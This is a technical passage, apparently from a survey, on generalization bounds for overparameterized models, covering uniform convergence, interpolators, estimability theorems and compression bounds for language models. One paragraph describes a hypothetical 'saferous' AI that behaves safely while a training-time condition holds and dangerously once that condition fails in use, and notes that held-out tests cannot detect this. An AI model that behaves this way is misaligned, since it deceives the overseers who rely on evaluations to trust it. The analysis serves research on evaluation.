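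The surrogate averages the classifiers that the learner would return for all possible values of the first k bits of each training input, so it does not depend on those bits. The wrong answers then spread over many different strings, and the average error on the bad sample falls to about 2^−k. By the formula in the paper, the bound on the original learner's generalization error is still above 1 when k is 10. The bound becomes useful when k is 20, a fifth of each input, where it is 0.014, and it falls to about 0.00001 when k is 30.

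### Regression with the label noise removed

The paper's other application is linear regression with more coefficients than examples. The inputs are Gaussian, and each label is a linear function of the input plus random noise with variance σ². Error now means average squared error, so the lowest possible true error is σ². Infinitely many coefficient vectors, called interpolators, fit the training labels exactly. The shortest is the minimum-norm interpolator, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

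This model fits all the noise in its training labels, yet its true error can approach σ² as the sample grows. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler proved this in 2019 for data they called benign. Roughly, the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others, far more than m. The model can fit the noise using the weak directions, where the noise has little effect on new predictions.

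Two-sided uniform convergence can't explain why the generalization error approaches σ². Negrea and colleagues prove that, for any set of samples with probability above two thirds, the bound can't converge to 1.5σ² or less.

Their surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolator for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Nobody could compute it in practice, because the noise is unknown, but it is useful in a proof. For benign data and a true coefficient vector that does not grow too large, the three terms behave as follows:

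- The difference in true error shrinks to zero, because fitting the noise does little harm on new data.
- The surrogate's generalization error also shrinks to zero, by a uniform convergence bound over all possible surrogates.
- The surrogate's extra training error approaches σ², because it misses each training label by exactly the noise in that label.

The sum approaches σ², as it should. But uniform convergence bounds only the second term, and Negrea and colleagues take the bound on the first from the 2019 proof. They originally claimed slightly weaker conditions than that proof needed, but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected theorem requires benign data. The surrogate therefore gives a new way to understand a known result but does not extend it to more kinds of data.

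Both applications require detailed knowledge of the data distribution, and neither gives a numerical bound for a real network. The decomposition is more general, and a compressed version of a trained network can also serve as a surrogate.

### Requiring closeness only for functions that fit the data

Zhou and colleagues keep the trained model and change what uniform convergence has to cover. In their version of the regression problem, each input has a few signal features, which help predict the label, and a very large number of junk features, which do not. The junk features have total variance λ, which grows with m, but more slowly. Each example's junk features are almost unrelated to any other example's, so the minimum-norm interpolator can use them to fit that example's noise without disturbing its predictions on other inputs. The interpolator's true error approaches σ².

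The usual approach is to bound the gap for every coefficient vector no longer than the trained one. Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest gap among these vectors grows without limit as m increases. The squared length of the trained vector is about σ²m/λ, while errors in estimating how the inputs vary shrink only like √(λ/m), so their product grows like √(m/λ). The theorem covers two-sided bounds, but Zhou and colleagues expect the one-sided gap to grow in the same way.

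They also extend Nagarajan and Kolter's argument to this problem. In the simplest case there are no signal features, so the labels are pure noise. Reversing the sign of every input produces an equally probable sample. An interpolator trained on the reversed sample predicts −y on the original inputs, where the label is y, so its squared error there is (2y)², which averages 4σ². Since its true error is close to σ², any two-sided bound must be at least 3σ². The result also covers problems with signal features and many other interpolators, including the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

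The solution is to consider only coefficient vectors that are short and also fit the training sample exactly:

sup { e(w) : ‖w‖ ≤ B and ê(w) = 0 }

This is enough to bound the error of an interpolating model, because the model belongs to the set as long as B is at least its length. The bad samples no longer matter, because a function with a large error on a bad sample doesn't fit that sample, so the set for that sample excludes that function. One-sided and two-sided bounds also become identical, because the training error is zero and the true error can't be negative.

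Considering only functions with no training errors is an old idea in learning theory. The finite-class bound for such functions relies on this restriction, and Valiant used it in 1984 to prove the first learning guarantees of this kind for data without noise. Zhou and colleagues show that it can also work with noisy labels.

They suspected that the largest true error in the set is about

B² · E‖x‖² / m

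where E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input. In the junk-feature problem, E‖x‖² is close to λ when λ is large. If B is the length of the minimum-norm interpolator, B² is about σ²m/λ, so the formula gives σ², the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that allowing vectors up to α times as long raises the limit to exactly α²σ². A model that fits the data with a norm 10 percent above the minimum therefore has a true error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit.

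When α is exactly 1, the set contains only the minimum-norm interpolator, and the "uniform" bound is just its true error. The result for α above 1 is more important because practical training rarely finds the exact minimum, and interpolators with slightly larger norms also generalize. Both a small norm and an exact fit to the data are necessary, since the gap between training and true error can be huge when either is missing.

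The constant in the formula also has to be exactly 1, since even a factor of 2 would give 2σ² instead of σ². An older general theorem implied a similar bound, but with a factor of up to 200,000(ln m)³.

### From junk features to Gaussian data in general

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove the suspected formula for linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. If B is at least the length of the true coefficient vector w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolator of length at most B satisfies

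e(w) ≤ (1 + γ) · B² · E‖x‖² / m

where γ shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/4). They also show that, when the data vary in enough weak directions, the minimum-norm interpolator has a length of at most about

‖w*‖ + σ√( m / E‖x‖² )

Using this length as B gives a true error of at most about

( σ + ‖w*‖ √( E‖x‖² / m ) )²

This approaches σ² if E‖x‖² grows more slowly than m. A refined version sets aside a few strong directions and replaces E‖x‖² with the variance in the remaining weak ones. It recovers the 2019 result on benign data under slightly more general conditions. The same method gives new results for interpolators that minimize the sum of the absolute values of their coefficients.

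For Gaussian regression, most of this bound can be estimated from data. The length of the trained vector is known, and the average squared length of the inputs is easy to measure. Using the bound also requires an upper limit on the length of w* and evidence that the inputs are Gaussian. The constants are large too. The paper shows that one constant in the general theorem is at most 66, and at that value the theorem applies at 95 percent confidence only with about 13,000 examples or more. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why a similar bound should hold only for Gaussian data, but they leave other distributions open. Their theorem covers linear models, so it doesn't give a numerical bound for a neural network.

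Restricting the class to interpolators with small norms doesn't always help, even for linear models. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the trained classifier has a typical training margin of 36 and a norm of 6√m, the smallest norm that achieves this margin. Without its signal weights, the classifier has a norm of about 5.66√m and a margin of 32, so it still fits every training example. Scaling it up to a margin of 36 increases its norm to about 6.36√m, only 6 percent above the minimum. But this classifier uses only noise, so its true error is 50 percent. Any bound that covers all classifiers within 10 percent of the minimum norm must therefore be at least 0.5. In the regression problem, the same 10 percent allowance only raises the error from σ² to 1.21σ².

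### An exact comparison in random-feature models

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, calculate how much the restriction to interpolators helps in a model closer to a neural network. The model has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, and the labels are a linear function of the input, with or without added noise.

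They derive exact formulas for three quantities in the limit where d, the number of examples and the number of hidden units all grow in proportion:

- The classical bound is the largest value of e − ê among all networks whose output weights are slightly larger than the minimum needed to fit the data.
- The restricted bound is the largest true error among the networks in this class that fit the data exactly.
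- The third quantity is the true error of the minimum-norm interpolator.

The table shows how these quantities change with the number of examples, m, when the number of hidden units is much larger than m. For noisy labels, all values have the noise variance subtracted, since no model can avoid that error.

| Quantity | Labels without noise | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classical bound | falls as 1/√m | grows as √m |
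| Restricted bound | falls as 1/m | stays constant |
| True error | falls as 1/m² | falls as 1/m |

With noisy labels, the squared norm needed to fit the data grows in proportion to the number of training examples, m. The classical bound is roughly this squared norm divided by √m, so it grows like √m. This bound is already one-sided, so dropping the absolute value isn't enough to keep a norm-based bound from becoming vacuous. Restricting the class to interpolators prevents the growth, but the resulting bound never approaches the lowest possible error, even though the model's error does.

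Without noise, all three quantities shrink to zero, but at different rates. Quadrupling the data halves the classical bound, cuts the restricted bound to a quarter and cuts the true error to a sixteenth. Uniform convergence correctly predicts that the model will generalize, but greatly underestimates how quickly the error falls as data is added. It predicts the effect of adding hidden units more accurately, since both bounds and the true error approach their limits at the same rate as the number of units grows.

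Yang and colleagues found the rates in the table by fitting straight lines to numerical values of their formulas. The formulas depend on two technical assumptions about random matrices that the researchers expect to hold but do not prove. Simulations with 500 hidden units, 300 examples and 200 dimensions agreed with the formulas. Evaluating the formulas requires knowing the input distribution, the strength of the linear signal and the amount of noise. The model's hidden weights never change, so the formulas don't apply to an ordinary trained network.

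### Bounds over the weights that training visits

Another approach lets the class depend on the training sample. Training passes through a sequence of weight settings, and a bound could cover only these settings. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most such bounds have the same form. Without constants, they limit the largest value of e(w) − ê(w) along the path by

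√( (complexity of the path + dependence on the sample + ln(1/δ)) / m )

The complexity term describes the geometry of the path. One version takes the shortest set of lines connecting all the visited points, raises each line's length to a power, and adds up the results. A path that stays in a few tight clusters has low complexity, even if the neural network has billions of weights.

The second term is necessary because the path was not fixed before the sample was drawn. If the path contains only the final weights, its complexity is negligible, and without the second term the bound would rely on an invalid application of Hoeffding's inequality to a function chosen using the data. The term is usually the mutual information between the path and the sample, which measures how much information one gives about the other. Leroux and colleagues report that nobody has a usable upper bound on it for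 the optimizers used to train deep networks.

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replace this term with a stability constant, β. They assume that if somebody replaces one training example and trains again, every point on the old path has a counterpart on the new path whose loss differs by at most β on average over the randomness of training. This has to hold for every possible input. For any J that divides m, the expected largest gap on the path is then at most

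2R_J + 2Jβ

where R_J is the expected Rademacher complexity of the path on J fresh examples. A larger J makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The best compromise makes both of order β^(1/3), apart from the complexity of the path. If β were 1/m, this would be 0.027 for 50,000 examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, the final bounds based on line lengths multiply it by at least 4, which gives at least 0.11.

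Proving that β is this small is difficult. For stochastic gradient descent on general losses, Tuci and colleagues need the step size to shrink in proportion to 1/k at step k. Their limit on β then grows at least in proportion to T/m for T training steps. Even a single pass through the data, one example at a time, takes m steps, so the limit doesn't shrink as m grows. They also estimated β numerically and found that it fell with more data, but they could only test some samples and inputs, and a guarantee needs a limit that holds for all possible samples and inputs.

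According to the survey, this approach recovers non-vacuous guarantees, but the survey's comparison of the bounds lists only their terms and assumptions, not their numerical values for trained networks. The survey also overstates the 2019 theorem as a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed class must be vacuous in deep learning because the class contains models that memorize noise. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform convergence fails in particular examples, even when every function in the class has a true error close to zero.

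Bounds over the path avoid the bad-sample argument because they are one-sided and compare the visited weights only with the sample that produced them, not with S′. But they can still be large. In the linear example, with a path that contains only the final weights, the mutual information is infinite because the sample determines these weights exactly and they can take a continuous range of values.

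The stability version also fails in this example. Suppose we train one classifier on the original training set and a second after replacing one example. The first classifier gets the noise-reversed version of the removed example wrong. The second was not trained on that example, so it almost certainly gets the reversed version right. The loss on this input changes by 1 however large m is, so β is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous. But replacing one example almost never changes the prediction on a typical new input, so a weaker assumption that averages over inputs might avoid the problem.

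## Can any bound computed from training data be tight for every task?

A bound is tight when it is close to the true error. When a class is too rich for the number of examples, no bound computed only from the training sample and the trained model can be tight for every task and every learning algorithm. The same sample and model can come from one task on which the model is always right and another on which it is often wrong, and the bound has the same value for both.

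This problem also affects one-sided bounds. In the regression problem with junk features, Zhou and colleagues expected the largest one-sided gap among short coefficient vectors to grow without limit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) later proved that it does. Other one-sided bounds might still work, so a general answer needs an argument that doesn't depend on how a bound is proved.

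### Least-norm regression

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, give such an argument for linear regression with noisy labels. The trained model is again the minimum-norm interpolator. They study bounds on its excess error, the amount by which its true error exceeds the lowest error any function could achieve. Their theorem covers every bound that meets three conditions:

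- It depends only on the trained model, the number of examples and the confidence level.
- It is valid for every distribution of inputs and labels whose tails are no heavier than those of a standard Gaussian.
- For a given model, up to doubling the number of examples raises the bound by at most a constant factor. Any bound that shrinks with more data meets this condition.

For some distributions with Gaussian inputs, the excess error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, where m is the number of examples. Yet for most sample sizes, any bound computed from the training data stays above a fixed positive constant at least half the time.

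The proof compares two distributions that lead to the same trained models. The first is uniform over a fixed set of 2m inputs drawn from a Gaussian, with noisy labels. A training set of about 1.39m examples covers about half of these inputs, and about 35 percent of the 2m inputs appear in it exactly once. The model has memorized a single noisy label for each of those, so its expected squared error on a fresh label is twice the noise variance, while the lowest possible is the noise variance itself. The excess error over the whole distribution is therefore at least about 0.35 times the noise variance, however large m is.

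In the second distribution, every input is a new draw from the Gaussian, so none repeats. Each label is the average of several noisy labels, and the number averaged varies in the same way as the number of repeats in the first distribution. The interpolator depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label at each. Merging the repeats in a sample from the first distribution therefore gives the same model, and the merged sample looks exactly like one of about m examples from the second. But under the second distribution the memorized inputs never recur, and the excess error shrinks towards zero. A valid bound must be large in the first case, so it is also large in the second. The third condition is needed because the two samples differ in size.

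The first two conditions are real restrictions. A bound that also used the training sample could take the repeated inputs into account. A bound for Gaussian inputs only, like the one by Koehler and colleagues, doesn't have to cover a distribution with just 2m possible inputs.

### Estimating the true error from the sample and the model

Gastpar and colleagues remove the first restriction by letting the bound use the whole training sample S as well as the trained model h. They ask whether any formula E(h, S) can estimate the true error. A class H is estimable with accuracy ε if a single formula satisfies

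|E(h, S) − e(h)| < ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever algorithm produced h from S. This must hold for every realizable distribution, meaning every distribution on which some function in H has zero error.

An accurate estimator yields a tight bound, because adding ε to an estimate that is within ε of the true value gives an upper limit at most 2ε too high. Conversely, a tight bound is itself an accurate estimate. Gastpar and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if it is tight for every combination of algorithm and distribution. On realizable distributions, such a bound exists exactly when the class is estimable.

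Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs, and the class contains all 256 ways of labelling them "yes" or "no". The training sample covers four inputs, all labelled "yes", and the trained model answers "yes" to everything. In one task, "yes" is correct for all eight inputs, so the model's true error is 0. In another, "yes" is correct for the four training inputs and "no" for the rest, so its true error is 0.5. The sample and the model are the same in both tasks, so any formula based on them gives the same estimate for both. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.25, which is off by 0.25 in each task.

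In the second task, which is an extreme case, coin flips decide the labels of the four unseen inputs. The model typically gets two of them wrong, which makes its true error 0.25. A single estimate for both this case and the case with zero error is off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

The general theorem gives the same figure. For a class with a large VC dimension d and m examples, where m is at most d/2, no estimator is accurate to better than about

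(d − m) / 4d

This equals 1/8 when m is d/2 and approaches 1/4 when d is much larger than m. With a VC dimension of a billion and 100,000 examples, it is practically 1/4.

The proof also shows that the failures are common. It takes d inputs that the class shatters and compares two ways of producing a sample and a model:

- Choose the correct labelling at random, draw a sample, and use an algorithm that happens to favour the correct labelling. The true error is 0.
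- Choose the correct labelling at random, draw a sample, and use a randomly chosen algorithm that fits the sample. The true error is almost always at least about (d − m)/2d.

In both cases, given the sample, the model is equally likely to be any labelling that fits it. Each combination of sample and model therefore has the same probability under both procedures, so no formula based on the sample and model can distinguish them. An estimator that is accurate at least half the time in the first case must fail about half the time in the second.

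An upper bound does even worse than an estimate because it can't take a value between the errors in the two cases. To be valid in the second case, it must nearly always be at least about (d − m)/2d, and it is just as large in the first case, where the model is perfect. When d is much larger than m, this value is close to 1/2, the error of random guessing. So on these tasks, a bound that is valid for all algorithms and distributions is almost always vacuous.

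The inputs in these tasks can be ordinary. Gastpar and colleagues give the example of a fixed collection of natural images, such as CIFAR, with a training sample half as large as the collection. The theorem applies if we assume nothing about how the labels relate to the images. But, as in the no-free-lunch argument for VC dimension, nearly all possible labellings follow no pattern, so we can infer little from failure on half of all combinations of algorithm and task about how often a bound fails on the tasks people care about. Bartlett and Long's result is more troubling in this respect, because the bounds they study fail on a plain regression problem with Gaussian inputs.

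### Which published bounds are affected

Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem covers VC and Rademacher bounds, norm and margin bounds, sharpness measures, some compression bounds, and PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior. They acknowledge that other researchers may disagree about which bounds it covers.

A margin bound for linear classifiers illustrates the problem. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, one linear classifier determines all the correct labels, and the algorithm returns that classifier whenever it fits the sample. The returned classifier then has zero true error. But some training inputs are likely to lie very close to the boundary between the classes, so the smallest margin is close to zero and the bound is large. The bound is valid but far from tight because it does not account for the algorithm's bias toward the correct classifier.

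### Learning well and knowing it

The theorem assumes that the formula doesn't take the algorithm into account, but knowing the algorithm can help a great deal. If an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same function, Hoeffding's inequality applies and the training error is an excellent estimate of the true error. Perhaps knowing that stochastic gradient descent trained a network would also be enough for a tight bound.

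In the second main result of the paper by Gastpar and colleagues, the estimator therefore has a complete description of the algorithm. Suppose two groups of tasks often produce identical samples, and no algorithm can do well on both groups with so few examples. An algorithm that learns the first group well must then often do badly on the second. Suppose a task from each group produces the same sample, and the algorithm's error is below ε on the first task and at least α on the second. Any estimate of that error is then off by at least (α − ε)/2 for one of the tasks. This minimum estimation error grows as the algorithm does better on the first group.

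The main example uses parity functions. A parity function takes a string of bits and returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed set of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. So if the correct rule is a parity function and the learner also returns one, the learner's true error is either 0 or 1/2.

A learner classifies three-bit strings with parity functions and prefers those that ignore the first bit when one of them fits the data. Its training sample is 110 with label 1 and 001 with label 0. Only two parity functions fit this sample, one that returns the first bit and one that returns the second. The learner chooses the second bit. Its true error is 0 if the correct rule is the second bit and 1/2 if the correct rule is the first bit. Knowing exactly how the learner works doesn't help to decide between these cases,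 and an estimate of 1/4 is off by 1/4 in both.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that this happens often for learners with such a preference. With fewer examples than bits, any estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability above 14 percent over the choice of task and sample. For learners that make no random choices and have at least six examples, the figure is 32 percent. Even 14 percent is too high for a guarantee at 95 percent confidence. In a similar problem with 11 possible labels, any estimator is off by about 0.45 in more than 40 percent of cases. For comparison, choosing between the two possible errors, 0 and about 0.9, by coin flip would be wrong half the time.

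Neural networks can represent parity functions, and some special architectures provably learn some of them by stochastic gradient descent, so the result applies to at least some networks. Its relevance to photographs or text is less clear. Changing one relevant bit always reverses a parity, whereas changing one pixel rarely changes what a photograph shows.

### Stable algorithms

In the follow-up *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) look for conditions under which a tight bound does or doesn't exist. One negative result concerns learners that always choose from a preferred set of functions when one of them fits the sample. For any class with a large VC dimension d, if the sample has at most √d/10 examples, there are a preferred set and a collection of tasks for which any estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6.

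This theorem requires a much richer class than the earlier one. With a VC dimension of a billion, it applies only up to about 3,000 examples, and reaching 100,000 examples would require a VC dimension of a trillion. It is an open question what happens between √d and d examples, where d is the VC dimension.

They also show that an algorithm has a tight bound if it is stable enough, meaning that its loss changes little when several training examples are removed. This helps because a model trained without those examples has nearly the same true error as the full model, and we can test it on the removed examples. The parity learner isn't stable, since removing a single example can turn a perfect answer into one that is wrong half the time.

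More generally, Gastpar and colleagues relate whether a tight bound exists to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss. If the true error hardly varies among the tasks that could have produced a given sample, that sample is enough to estimate the error. This stability depends on the collection of tasks as well as the algorithm, so claiming it for a real network requires an assumption about both.

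### Where the assumptions come from

In the original paper, Gastpar and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain tight bounds for overparameterized models. A theorem could specify the natural distributions on which its bound is meant to be tight. Or it could make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the trade-off, which requires showing that the algorithm can't learn any of the groups of tasks that cause it. They recommend that future work study particular combinations of algorithm and distribution.

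Choosing a smaller class doesn't avoid the need for an assumption, as an example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows. An unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and the training data show that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, fits these data, and so does x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), calculated modulo 19. At x = 0, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 9. The first belongs to the class of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, and the second to the class of functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Both classes have 361 members, so a bound based on class size is the same for both functions.

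The same is true of finer measures. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that adding any fixed function to every member of a class doesn't change the class's Rademacher complexity, and that flipping every member's outputs on any chosen set of inputs doesn't change its VC dimension. These measures can show that a class is small enough to avoid overfitting, but not that it contains a good function for the task. Experience with earlier tasks doesn't settle this either, because using it requires assuming that new tasks resemble old ones.

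Testing on held-out data also avoids this limitation. In the parity example, each fresh example has a one-in-two chance of exposing the wrong rule, so the chance that ten all fail to expose it is about one in a thousand. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern estimates based on the training sample alone. Gastpar and colleagues want a bound to also predict how algorithms behave under many conditions and help people design better ones. By that standard, they find some numerically tight information-theoretic bounds little more useful than a validation set, because these bounds don't show which properties of the task and algorithm made learning succeed.

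Held-out data don't help if conditions change after training. Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" behaviour as safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training but later stops holding in use, safe responses to training questions, or to held-out questions from the same distribution, would fit both a saferous system and a safe one.

### Tight on a particular task

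None of these theorems prevents a bound from being tight on a particular task. Suppose that a class shatters a million inputs and that, before seeing any data, somebody gives each function h a weight P(h). The function that always answers "yes" gets half the total weight, and all the other labellings share the rest equally. If the union bound divides the allowed failure probability δ in proportion to these weights, every function with no training errors satisfies

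e(h) ≤ ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / m

With 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the bound is 0.0004 for "always yes" and about 69 for any other labelling. It is valid for every task but tight only when "always yes" is correct and training finds it. A poor choice of weights makes the bound loose but not false. A user who wants a certificate can therefore calculate the bound and check whether it is small, without proving that the weights suit the task.

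Gastpar and colleagues similarly think the tightness of Dziugaite and Roy's non-vacuous bound for handwritten digits depends on an unstated assumption, such as that stochastic gradient descent usually ends near its starting point, at a solution where small changes to the weights barely affect the training error. They also accept that some researchers may not care about uniform tightness, since anyone can compute a bound for a trained network and often check how tight it is.

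## Which bounds for large networks are not vacuous?

In the "always yes" example, the bound was small because somebody had given the right function a large weight in advance. A large network can compute too many functions to weight one by one, so compression bounds give more weight to functions that take fewer bits to describe. Researchers have used this rule to prove non-vacuous bounds for networks with billions of parameters, as long as a short file can record what training changed.

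### Weighting functions by their description length

Before seeing the data, we choose a code, which is a rule that turns strings of bits into functions. No valid string may be the beginning of another, so that a decoder can detect where each one ends. If the string for a function h has length K(h), tossing a fair coin for each bit produces it with probability 2^−K(h). A sequence of tosses can begin with at most one valid string, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

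The finite-class bound divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among all functions. A compression bound instead gives h the share δ · 2^−K(h). Setting Hoeffding's one-sided limit, exp(−2mt²), equal to this share and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h at once:

e(h) ≤ ê(h) + √( (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

An ordinary computer file doesn't mark its own end, so for a file of C bits, K(h) ln 2 becomes C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The 2 ln C term adds only 0.3 percent at 8,000 bits.

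*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that the compression bound becomes the textbook finite-class bound if all functions get equal weights. The compression bound therefore covers every function in the class, including those that memorize noise. It can still be small because each function has its own penalty. VC, Rademacher and finite-class bounds become vacuous because they give every function a penalty based on the richness of the whole class.

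*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) traces this idea to a 1987 theorem by Blumer and colleagues, in which the number of examples a learner needs depends on the length of the description it outputs.

A penalty of 0.1 allows only about one bit for every 35 training examples, or about 1,440 bits for 50,000 examples. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 1.6 million parameters, so even at one bit per parameter, its penalty would be about 3.4.

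Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem still applies to the two-sided version of this bound. In their linear example, the noise weights encode the training sample, so no code fixed in advance can describe most of the trained classifiers in fewer than about 2.9 bits per example. Compression bounds are non-vacuous only when training produces a classifier with a shorter description.

PAC-Bayes bounds can reduce the bit count further by not specifying weights more precisely than necessary. Suppose that about a million (2^20) weight settings work equally well and that each has a 1,000-bit description. Specifying one of them takes 1,000 bits, but drawing one at random from the group takes only 980, because the KL term measures how improbable the group is under the prior. The guarantee then covers the average error of a random draw.

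### From handwritten digits to language models

Dziugaite and Roy obtained their error bounds of 16 to 22 percent for handwritten digits by searching for the distribution over weights that minimized the bound. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues trained networks only within a small subspace of the possible weights, then rounded the coordinates to a few values. For a network with millions of parameters, they proved with 95 percent confidence that the error on CIFAR-10 was at most 16.6 percent. They also found that large networks can be compressed much further than previously known.

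Lotfi's group later extended the method to language models, whose loss has no maximum because a model can give the correct next token a probability close to zero. As *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* explains, the solution is to mix the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over the vocabulary of V tokens. Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α) bits. To keep the description short, the group combined a small adapter with a random subspace. The resulting bounds covered compressed versions of models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2. *Sparse Semantic Dimension* objects that this compression made the models substantially worse.

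### A bound for reinforcement learning

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a model trained by reinforcing those of its answers that pass a program's check. This is the closest case to a debater trained by reinforcement learning, although here a program decides the reward instead of a judge. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is the model's accuracy, and the guarantee is a lower limit on it.

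Language models usually pick each token at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Zhu and colleagues use a standard trick to separate this randomness from the model. Adding an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total selects each token with exactly the right probability. Drawing all these numbers in advance makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt, the numbers and the model. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each model fixed in advance, as it does to a classifier.

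Suppose there are m prompts, the model writes n answers to each, and a file of C bits records how training changed the model. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such change satisfies

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

The 1 in the first bracket accounts for generalizing to new prompts, and 1/√n accounts for the limited number of answers per prompt. With 64 answers per prompt, the second term is one eighth of the first. To save computing time, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts, which weakens the bound by another 2.2 points.

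The file only has to describe the change from the base model, which was fixed before training. The formula also doesn't depend on how training found the change. Zhu and colleagues use this freedom to search with a large adapter and then store the result in a small one:

1. They train a teacher, which is the model Qwen3.5-4B with an ordinary adapter, by reinforcement learning. The base model has 4 billion parameters.
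2. They give a second copy of the base model, the student, a much smaller adapter called TinyLoRA. It has 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in total. These numbers set the strengths of fixed random matrices.
3. The student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. This on-policy distillation gives it far more information than one pass or fail per answer.
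4. They round each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values and compress the list.

For mathematics, the final file has 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. It includes 80 bits for the five values and 4 bits to identify which of ten rounding schemes they chose. Those 4 bits are necessary because they compared the schemes after seeing the data. The random matrices add no bits because every possible student used the same seed.

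The table shows the bit counts that Zhu and colleagues report and the penalties, in percentage points, that their formulas give at 95 percent confidence.

| Domain | Prompts | Bits | Penalty for new prompts | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Database queries (text-to-SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

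The totals agree with the paper's statement that the guarantees lie within 6 to 11 points of the students' measured accuracy. However, the text gives a 7 to 8 point penalty for new prompts in the first three domains, which doesn't fit the file sizes for two of them. At 456,285 prompts, that penalty corresponds to a file of about 6,400 to 8,400 bits. The mathematics file matches this, but the programming and general knowledge files are too small. Since the totals agree, the discrepancy probably doesn't affect the guarantees.

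In all four domains, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51 points. Some of this improvement may come from learning the required answer format. On database queries, for example, the base model scored only about 5 percent, and the checker rejects any answer without the right tags. The students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy. The guarantee covers only the student, so a developer who relies on it has to accept lower accuracy than the teacher's.

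Both the tiny adapter and the distillation were necessary. An ordinary adapter on the same 4-billion-parameter model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding, even in its smallest form. With 456,285 prompts, the penalty for new prompts exceeds 1 by itself once the file is larger than about 1.3 million bits. Training the tiny adapter by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the guarantees by 15 points on average. A 2-billion-parameter model with a small ordinary adapter didn't help either, because the guarantee was below that model's accuracy before training.

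The bound also depends on the large number of prompts. With the same 7,726-bit file, the penalty for new prompts would be 16 points at 100,000 prompts and 52 points at 10,000.

Testing on unused prompts would have given a tighter guarantee in these experiments. Each stage of training ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so the two stages together used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 mathematics prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing a finished model on 4,096 of the remaining prompts would give a margin of 1.9 points, for the teacher as well as the student. The compression bound has an advantage when training needs every available prompt.

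Zhu and colleagues use such a test to measure how the students perform outside their own domain. There is no compression penalty here because the students were not trained on the test prompts. The mathematics student's guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy, while the database student's guaranteed accuracy on mathematics was 4 points below the base model's.

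The main theorem assumes that the base model doesn't depend on the prompts, and that the prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as future prompts. Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, after several of the public datasets in the experiment, so its pretraining data may have included some of their questions. If so, the 7,726 bits would leave out information about those questions that the base model already contained.

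### Certifying the original network

Compression bounds apply to the compressed network. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) object that a good guarantee for a modified network implies little about the original, because the difference between the two is generally not bounded.

*Bound to Disagree* deals with this by estimating how often the original network disagrees with a simpler surrogate. The original can be wrong on an input only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so its true error is at most the surrogate's true error plus the probability of disagreement. A standard bound limits the first term, and fresh unlabeled examples are enough to estimate the second. Negrea and colleagues' decomposition needed a proof that the original and the surrogate had similar true errors, and this estimate replaces that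 proof.

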